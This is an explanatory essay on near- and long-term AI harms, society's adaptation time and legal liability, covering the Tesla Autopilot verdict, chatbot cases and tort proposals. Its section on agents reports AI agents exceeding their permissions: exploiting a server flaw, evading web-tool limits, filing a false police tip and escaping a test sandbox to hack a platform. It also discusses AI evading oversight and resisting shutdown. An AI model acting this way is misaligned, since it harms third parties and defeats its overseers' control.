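# Near and distant problems of AI and automation, and whether society has time to adapt

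## What makes a problem near or distant, and what adapting to it requires

The debate over near and distant problems of artificial intelligence (AI) is about the harm AI and automation do now, the harm they may do later, and whether society can adapt before the later harm arrives. It goes back at least to 1960. The debate matters because governments have limited attention, money and political time, and a government that expects a danger in three years will use them differently from one that expects it in thirty.

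Two problems sit near opposite ends of the range. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, as DW reported, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

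The other problem, which has not happened, is that people might lose control of an AI system more capable than they are. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, this could happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

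Most people would call the crash a near problem and loss of control a distant one, but it is less obvious what they would mean by "near" and "distant".

### Four senses of "near" and "distant"

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) identifies four separate ideas in other researchers' definitions of near- and long-term issues: when the effects on society arrive, how certain they are, how severe they are, and how capable the AI has to be to cause them. Some writers switched between these ideas within a single definition. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy careers, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is already grappling with, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

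The two opening problems differ in all four respects, which is why the ambiguity is easy to miss.

| | The Key Largo crash | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Date of arrival | 2019 | Unknown |
| Certainty | Established in court | Disputed among experts |
| Severity | One death and one severe injury | Possibly all of society, possibly for good |
| AI required | A product already on sale | Systems that can evade oversight, plan far ahead and resist shutdown |

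Each row is a matter of degree, and many problems are not clearly near or distant. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether unfair decisions by today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations, which would be a distant effect of a present-day capability. They also point to the effects that current trends might have in particular industries over five to ten years, a subject researchers had neglected because it belonged to neither cluster. Severity also depends on how often a problem recurs. A single car crash is minor compared with the collapse of human control, but the harm from a fault that recurs across a large fleet of cars adds up.

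Confusing the different senses of "near" and "distant" has led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which few experts expected such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger in advance. A date alone cannot settle that, because someone who expects superhuman AI in fifty years can still think preparation should start now if it might take sixty.

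### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The idea that the response might take longer than the danger allows is older than the camps that now argue about it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He granted that we may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but he worried that we would understand it too late. A fast machine can finish its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, and human criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

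Wiener's most everyday example is a bottle factory. The owner programs it for maximum output, and it fills the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the business is bankrupt. The factory is not cleverer than its owner, who could have switched it off on any day of those six months but lacked the information to know it was necessary. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but the patient cannot stand because the brain gets no signal of their position. Correcting a machine requires both a way to stop it and information that arrives early enough to act on.

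Wiener thought that learning machines made the problem worse. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, IBM's checkers-playing machine could beat the person who had programmed it, and its programmers no longer had an effective understanding of many of the steps it took to choose its moves.

He also extended the point to slow processes, arguing that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. Science, for example, develops so slowly compared with a single career that 50 years count as a day, and an individual scientist sees only a small part of where the work is leading. The modern worry about harms that build up too gradually for anyone to correct also involves a mismatch in time scales.

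Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in *Science* that September, drawing the opposite conclusion from an example he knew at first hand. His paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) had shown that a computer could learn to beat the author of its program after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors whose weights nobody had specified. Samuel wrote in his reply that a machine is not a genie and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Unless it malfunctions, he argued, it puts out only what people have put in, and any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from the programmer's rules.

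This fairly answers the fear that the computers of 1960 might want something, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner told it to do and ruins the owner anyway. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) raised a different objection in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, calling Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had by then done a great deal of good. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* likewise counts Wiener among the prophets whose predictions failed. The record does count against anyone who expected disaster by 1981. But it is evidence about whether and when harm comes, and Wiener's central claim was about whether people could react in time once it did.

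By the 2010s the disagreement had produced two groups. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) calls them "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on the radically transformative AI that may come in the long term. Baum traced the futurists to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned of self-improving machines in 1965. The presentists emerged when the early predictions failed and most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems. Baum thought the quarrel largely wasteful, since some measures would help with both kinds of AI. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) calls the divide a mistake.

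### What adaptation consists of

Both groups need some account of what a response would look like. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a chain of events. Someone develops an AI capability, and it diffuses, meaning that it becomes available to more users. Someone then uses it in a way that could do harm. That use causes an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact, such as deaths, economic loss or damage to national security.

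Governments and companies can step in at the first two links, by not building a system or by limiting who gets it. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become harder as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Societal adaptation leaves the AI ability and its spread as they are, and changes other things to reduce the harm. Bernardi and colleagues compare it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

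They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate each with a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick particular employees into giving access to a company's systems. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can keep its staff's names and contact details out of reach, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter. Defence is meant to make the emails fail once they are sent. The company trains its staff, installs software that flags suspicious messages, and restricts its most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. Remedy starts once the criminal is in. Suppose the company makes weapons and the criminal sells the designs to a foreign state. False documents planted among the real ones would make the stolen files less useful. Governments could also weaken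 the incentives for engineers to work for the buyer, which may need their unwritten know-how to build anything from the designs.

The same division fits the two opening problems, though not equally well. Damages for a crash are a remedy for the victims, and the prospect of paying them may also lead other manufacturers to avoid the harm. For loss of control, Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual version in which institutions hand decisions to AI because it looks more efficient each time. Avoidance would then mean limits on automating high-stakes decisions, and defence would mean human approval and audits. Their proposed remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from their positions, much as competition authorities intervene against companies, but this works only while the agencies still have the power to do it. When the harm is the loss of the means of correction,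 society has to rely almost entirely on avoidance and defence.

To put any of this into effect, society assesses the risk, chooses among possible responses, and implements them while measuring whether they work, then repeats the cycle. Implementation is often the slowest step. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, institutions without the money or skill to act, and the difficulty of coordinating between countries.

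Resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt, is hard to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate indicators for a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt in the longer term. For cyberattacks, for example, patch adoption rates would be an indicator of the capacity to cope, and the supply of future security specialists would be an indicator of the capacity to adapt. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, they found several things to improve, such as medical stockpiles, but could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody had defined how much resilience is enough.

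### Warning time and adaptation time

Wiener's point and the three-step cycle combine into a simple test. Warning time is the time between the first evidence good enough to act on and the arrival of serious harm. Adaptation time is the time society needs to recognise the problem, decide on a response and put it in place. Society is in time only if

recognition + decision + implementation < warning time.

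In a hypothetical case, researchers publish good evidence that a new kind of AI-assisted fraud will cause serious losses in 24 months. Regulators need 9 months to accept the finding, the legislature then needs 12 to pass a law, and banks need another 18 to install what the law requires. Adaptation takes 39 months, 15 more than society has. When the serious losses begin, the law is three months old and the banks are a sixth of the way through their work.

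Society can close the shortfall by getting more warning or by adapting faster. Better monitoring might have produced the evidence earlier, or developers might delay the release that makes the fraud possible. Without a faster response, these measures would have to add more than 15 months of warning. If instead incident reports cut recognition to 6 months, a law drafted in advance cuts the decision to 5, and banks that have already run trials need only 12, the total falls to 23 months and society adapts just in time. A mixture is probably more realistic. Delaying the harm by eight months and shortening the response by eight would give 32 months of warning against 31 of adaptation.

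The arithmetic is a simplification, because stages can overlap, as when banks begin work based on a draft bill. More seriously, nobody knows the warning time in advance, and people will dispute when the evidence became good enough to act on. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is young and often too entrenched to change by the time they are clear. The essay recommends studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead, a range where current trends offer some guidance and it is still possible to change course.

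A shortfall also does more harm with some problems than with others, so severity matters to the test even though it is not part of the sum. If the fraud victims can get their money back, the damage from acting 15 months late is limited to those months. But if the harm is irreversible, acting even one month late may be as bad as never acting.

How far off a harm is, by contrast, matters less than one might expect. Good evidence of a harm due next year may have been accumulating for a decade, which gives it a long warning time, while the first usable evidence of a harm twenty years off may appear only three months before it strikes. The Key Largo crash was an immediate problem, yet more than six years passed between the collision and a jury's verdict.

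Some people want to deal with present harms first. They argue that institutions owe their attention to those whom AI is already hurting, and that concern about distant dangers can divert that attention. Advocates of gradual deployment think AI spreads slowly enough for courts, regulators, firms and workers to learn as it comes, so they expect long warning times and fairly quick recognition of problems. Their opponents expect some problems to arrive without usable warning, or to grow so slowly that nobody corrects them. Others think policy can change the timing. Some of them favour nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, while others would use the time before an ability spreads, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it.

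## Legal liability and other problems of AI already in use

Someone injured by an automated system can usually sue under existing law. This makes liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, one of the few responses to AI that societies already have. How much it helps with later problems depends on how long courts take and which harms they can address.

### How a claim works

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI system to check prescriptions. The system approves two drugs that are dangerous together, the pharmacist dispenses them, and the patient is badly hurt. The patient could sue the pharmacist, who used the system; the pharmacy, which deployed it; or the company that developed it. Many claimants sue everyone they can identify and leave the court to divide the responsibility. Contracts between the defendants may then change how much each one pays.

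In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates. A pharmacist who never looked at the prescription probably breached that duty. The case against the pharmacy depends on what it knew about the system's errors, and the case against the developer depends on whether it tested the system as a careful company would have.

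Product liability shifts attention from the defendant's conduct to the product. In most American states the patient must show that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be in the manufacture of one unit, the design, or the warnings. Every copy of a program is the same, so AI cases are mostly about design and warnings. Many courts require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The liability is "strict" in that a careful manufacturer can still lose, although comparing designs often comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful.

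Opaque software makes both defect and causation hard to prove. An engineer can show a court a cracked brake pipe, but an AI system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can identify which of them led it to approve the two drugs. The system may also answer the same question differently the next day. By the time the patient's lawyers investigate, the developer may have replaced the model, and the developer holds the logs and test results. Proving that another design would have spared the patient could mean paying experts to rebuild and rerun the system, which only a large claim can justify. Responsibility is also disputed because a person is usually involved. The developer will argue that the pharmacist should have caught the error, while the pharmacist will say that this was the system's purpose.

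### Vehicles

In Benavides v. Tesla, Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault because he was distracted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jury put 33% of the blame on the company. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensation to Naibel Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Dillon Angulo. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

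The trial also showed how hard it can be to get evidence out of a car. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. Few victims of a minor accident could afford that kind of technical help.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In November 2026 it was still asking the judges to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that Tesla misled the driver about how safe Autopilot was and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). These positions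 aren't really opposites, since a driver can be reckless partly because of what a company has led him to believe.

Outsiders have taken sides in the case because the ruling could affect many other products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposes any duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want a judgment for Tesla or a new trial. Failing that, they want punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that damages encourage innovation by rewarding companies for making safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

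In December 2023, well before the jury's verdict, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The recall followed an investigation by the federal road safety agency.

Driverless taxis, which arrived years later than their developers forecast, make it simpler to decide whom to sue. Nobody is at the wheel, and the company that operates the car has usually also developed the driving software. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. By May 2024 Cruise had reportedly settled with the victim for at least $8 million, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service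 that December.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is the main American operator, and by early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Its liability record so far looks good. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and found 9 claims for property damage, where human drivers would have generated about 78, and 2 for bodily injury, where they would have generated about 26. Waymo had an interest in the result, but claims are a fairly objective measure because somebody outside the company has to file them. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue the company a notice when one of its driverless cars commits a traffic violation.

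### Chatbots

Chatbots can harm people through what they tell them. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

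In Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had given a customer a wrong answer. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. The customer didn't have to show how the chatbot worked, because the wrong answer was on the screen and the loss was the difference between two fares.

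Confident wrong answers remain common, though rates vary widely between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 11% and 4%. These are not shares of all answers, and the effort settings differed, so small gaps mean little. But a claimant who has to show that a better design was available could cite a gap as large as that between 59% and 4%. Human review does not catch every error either. In 2025 Anthropic's own lawyers apologised to a court after their manual review missed that Claude had given a real article an invented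 title and authors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team*.

Lawsuits over users' deaths are much harder than Moffatt's claim. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversation with a character on Character.AI, a companion app made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The defendants argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at such an early stage. She also let product liability claims proceed if they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not the ideas its characters expressed.

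That distinction gives claimants a way to treat a chatbot as a product, but nobody tested it at trial. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. Character Technologies had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, under pressure from regulators and families.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, encouraged his suicidal thinking and steered him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that he broke the terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against the company, four of them over deaths.

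Causation is the hardest question in these cases. A suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's decision to die. The transcripts help the families because they preserve exact words and dates, which few records of human influence do. They may also help OpenAI if they show repeated referrals to a crisis line. By January 2026 no court had decided after a trial whether a chatbot's developer was liable for a user's death. OpenAI and Character Technologies had both changed their products by then. OpenAI added parental controls about a month after the Raines sued.

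### Agents

AI agents, which use websites and run code with little human direction, can cause harm that nobody asked for. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens and fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

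The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. In a typical case, a model was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the server that would return any file, read the script's own code, and used a flaw in it to finish the calculation (Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

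The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic had set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

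Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, so anyone with a claim would know whom to sue, but it is less clear that anyone has a claim. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) points out that Pennsylvania makes it a crime for "a person" to give the police information while knowing that he has none. Claude is not a legal person, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. A negligence claim requires an injury, and the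 tip injured nobody because it ended up in a spam folder.

Suppose instead that detectives had believed the tip and arrested someone who lived nearby. That person could argue that a careful company would have barred an unsupervised model from submitting forms to the police, and the gap in the instructions would be strong evidence. Anthropic could reply that the real cause was the detectives' decision to arrest someone on an anonymous tip. If a human employee had sent the tip in the course of their work, the victim might not need to show that the company itself was careless, because employers are generally liable for their employees' wrongs. No such rule yet covers software, though the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

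The university has a stronger position in the server case, because someone used its machine without permission. But American computer crime laws generally require intent or knowledge, and it is unclear whose intent would count. Other cases involve a second company. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It said this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A victim would probably sue both companies and leave them to dispute which was responsible for the misunderstanding.

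Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", a provision quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Claimants must still prove their case, including causation, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

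On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a suit against OpenAI that relies on this law. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part, and that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

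The suit may fail before a judge reaches the question of autonomous agents. Hugging Face, the obvious victim, is not a party. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST claims that the breach harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. OpenAI will probably argue that the group chose to do this. If that argument succeeds, the new law will remain untested, and a business that wants to stay on good terms with a major AI developer may never bring a case that would test it.

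### From harm to judgment

| Case | Harm | Outcome | Time from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | April 2019 | Verdict in August 2025; appeal pending in November 2026 | 6 years 3 months to verdict |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | November 2022 | Judgment in February 2024 | 15 months |
| Cruise pedestrian | October 2023 | Reported settlement by May 2024 | About 7 months, no judgment |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | February 2024 | Settlement agreed in January 2026 | About 22 months, no judgment |
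| Raine v. OpenAI | April 2025 | Suit filed in August 2025 | No judgment by January 2026 |
| LASST v. OpenAI | July 2026 | Suit filed in September 2026 | Pending |
| Philadelphia tip | July 2026 | No known claim | None |

Moffatt's case was quick because the sum was small, the facts were visible on screen and the tribunal exists to settle such disputes cheaply. The Benavides case took five times as long just to reach a verdict. Settlements come sooner, but they create no precedent and often keep the evidence private, so other companies and later victims learn less.

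These times overstate the delay in one respect, because companies respond to the prospect of losing. Character Technologies and OpenAI both changed their products before any verdict. The table also leaves out the time it takes a victim to find out what happened, before any lawsuit. The Philadelphia police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the Trump administration has since required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. This may help future claimants as much as a change in liability law.

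### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has tried to make liability easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985, when most products were physical objects. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products placed on the market or put into service from that date, as Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains. Software will fall under strict liability for the first time, whether supplied alone, in a device or as part of a service, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss.

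If the patient hurt by the pharmacy's AI system presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer may rebut these presumptions, but the burden of proof is now on the party that has the logs. This addresses the problem of opaque software and probably matters more than whether liability is strict.

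Because software changes after its sale, a missing security update can also count as a defect, according to the law firm Reed Smith, which adds that a company cannot exclude its liability by contract. Claimants can recover for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount (Inside Privacy). In Europe, a family like Garcia's would still have to prove its case, but it could argue from the start that the app was a product and that psychological harm counts as damage.

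The directive would not have helped Moffatt, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It also does not cover discrimination, or free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, according to 24hour-AR's *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)*. If a developer updates an AI service every few weeks, lawyers will have to argue over when an update becomes a new product.

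A second law was supposed to cover some of what this one leaves out. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with the new product rules, to help people who sue for negligence and other kinds of fault. Under the proposal, judges could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. A rejected job applicant might have used the directive against an employer whose screening software discriminated.

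In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no foreseeable agreement among governments and the European Parliament. Industry groups had argued that the product liability rules and the EU's AI Act were enough, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of giving in to industry lobbying. Fault-based claims therefore remain under 27 sets of national law. The revised Product Liability Directive was adopted, but it was proposed before ChatGPT was released and will have taken more than four years from proposal to application.

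### Insurers

Liability insurance can give companies a reason to be careful before a case reaches court. An insurer that expects to pay for a company's mistakes can charge the company more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it until it improves.

So far much of the insurance industry has moved to limit its exposure to AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from their policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions then. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies. An association of property and casualty insurers has also signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief supporting Tesla.

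Insurers worry most about many losses at once. They can survive one enormous claim, and they can price thousands of small ones if the accidents are independent, as car crashes mostly are. But when thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault can cause losses at all of them in the same week. Insurers also lack the decades of claims data for AI that they have for cars, which is why Waymo's comparison with Swiss Re was useful to them.

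Some insurers do sell cover for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Canadian firm Armilla began selling AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. But the sums are small compared with the harms under discussion. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, little more than the Benavides verdict, though another of the newspaper's sources thought the $300 million figure too high.

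### Where liability runs out

Liability works best for harms like the Key Largo crash, with a known victim, a limited loss and a defendant who can pay. It does less about harms that are spread thinly over many people or that no one clearly caused. A young worker who never gets an interview because employers now use AI for junior tasks has lost something, but no company has wronged her in a way that a court would recognise.

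Liability also deters less when the damage could exceed everything the defendant owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can lose only its assets will treat any larger disaster as if it cost no more than those assets are worth. It will take too little care, take part in the dangerous activity too often, and have little reason to buy insurance for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

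Legal liability can give a developer too little reason to prevent damage that exceeds its assets. Consider a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in assets that is about to release a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would want the developer to spend up to that amount to remove the danger. But a court could collect at most $50 billion, so the developer's expected loss from lawsuits is only $5 million. That gives it a reason to spend just 0.5% of what the danger warrants. If the catastrophe would kill everyone or destroy the courts, lawsuits give the developer no reason to spend even that much.

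In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of harm too large to compensate before such harm occurs. When an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done harm on that scale, courts would add punitive damages, so that the award reflects the risk the developer took as well as the actual damage. Weil would also apply strict liability to the development of the most dangerous systems and require their developers to carry insurance.

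If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, *A* the developer's assets and *q* the chance of a near miss that reaches court, the award has to be about

*p* × (*H* − *A*) / *q*.

For the hypothetical developer, the uncollectable part of the expected harm is $995 million. If the same carelessness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, the punitive award should be $9.95 billion. The developer can pay that, so it has a reason to spend about the right amount on safety before release. Weil's approach can work even if courts are slow, as long as developers expect the award eventually. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which know the most about their own systems.

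The calculation works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. With a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, the award would have to be $99.5 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. A danger that gives no small-scale warning would produce no award.

American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would allow them without either. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, the hypothetical award would be 995 times the compensation. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the possible victims of a catastrophe are outside it. Legislation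 could loosen the requirement of malice or recklessness more easily than the other two restrictions, which rest on the Constitution.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Experts' estimates of the chance of losing control of AI differ by far more than a factor of ten, and the award would be proportional to the estimate the jury used. A defender of the proposal can fairly answer that the present system also uses an estimate, because it treats the probability as zero. But a company facing a $10 billion award would still want a better reason for the amount.

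Large damage awards would give developers a reason to avoid looking for near misses, or to keep quiet about the ones they find. Anthropic searched its own records, found the Philadelphia tip and reported it, despite some embarrassment. It might have searched less thoroughly if the finding could have cost it billions. Weil's proposal would therefore need a duty to report incidents, with harsher penalties for hiding an incident than the damages for admitting it.

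## The case for dealing with present harms first

Many people harmed by AI have no claim that a court would recognise. A group of AI ethics researchers wants governments to help these people before preparing for dangers that may never arrive. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft calling superintelligence a distraction from the problems of existing AI. Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 then made the disagreement much more prominent.

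In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

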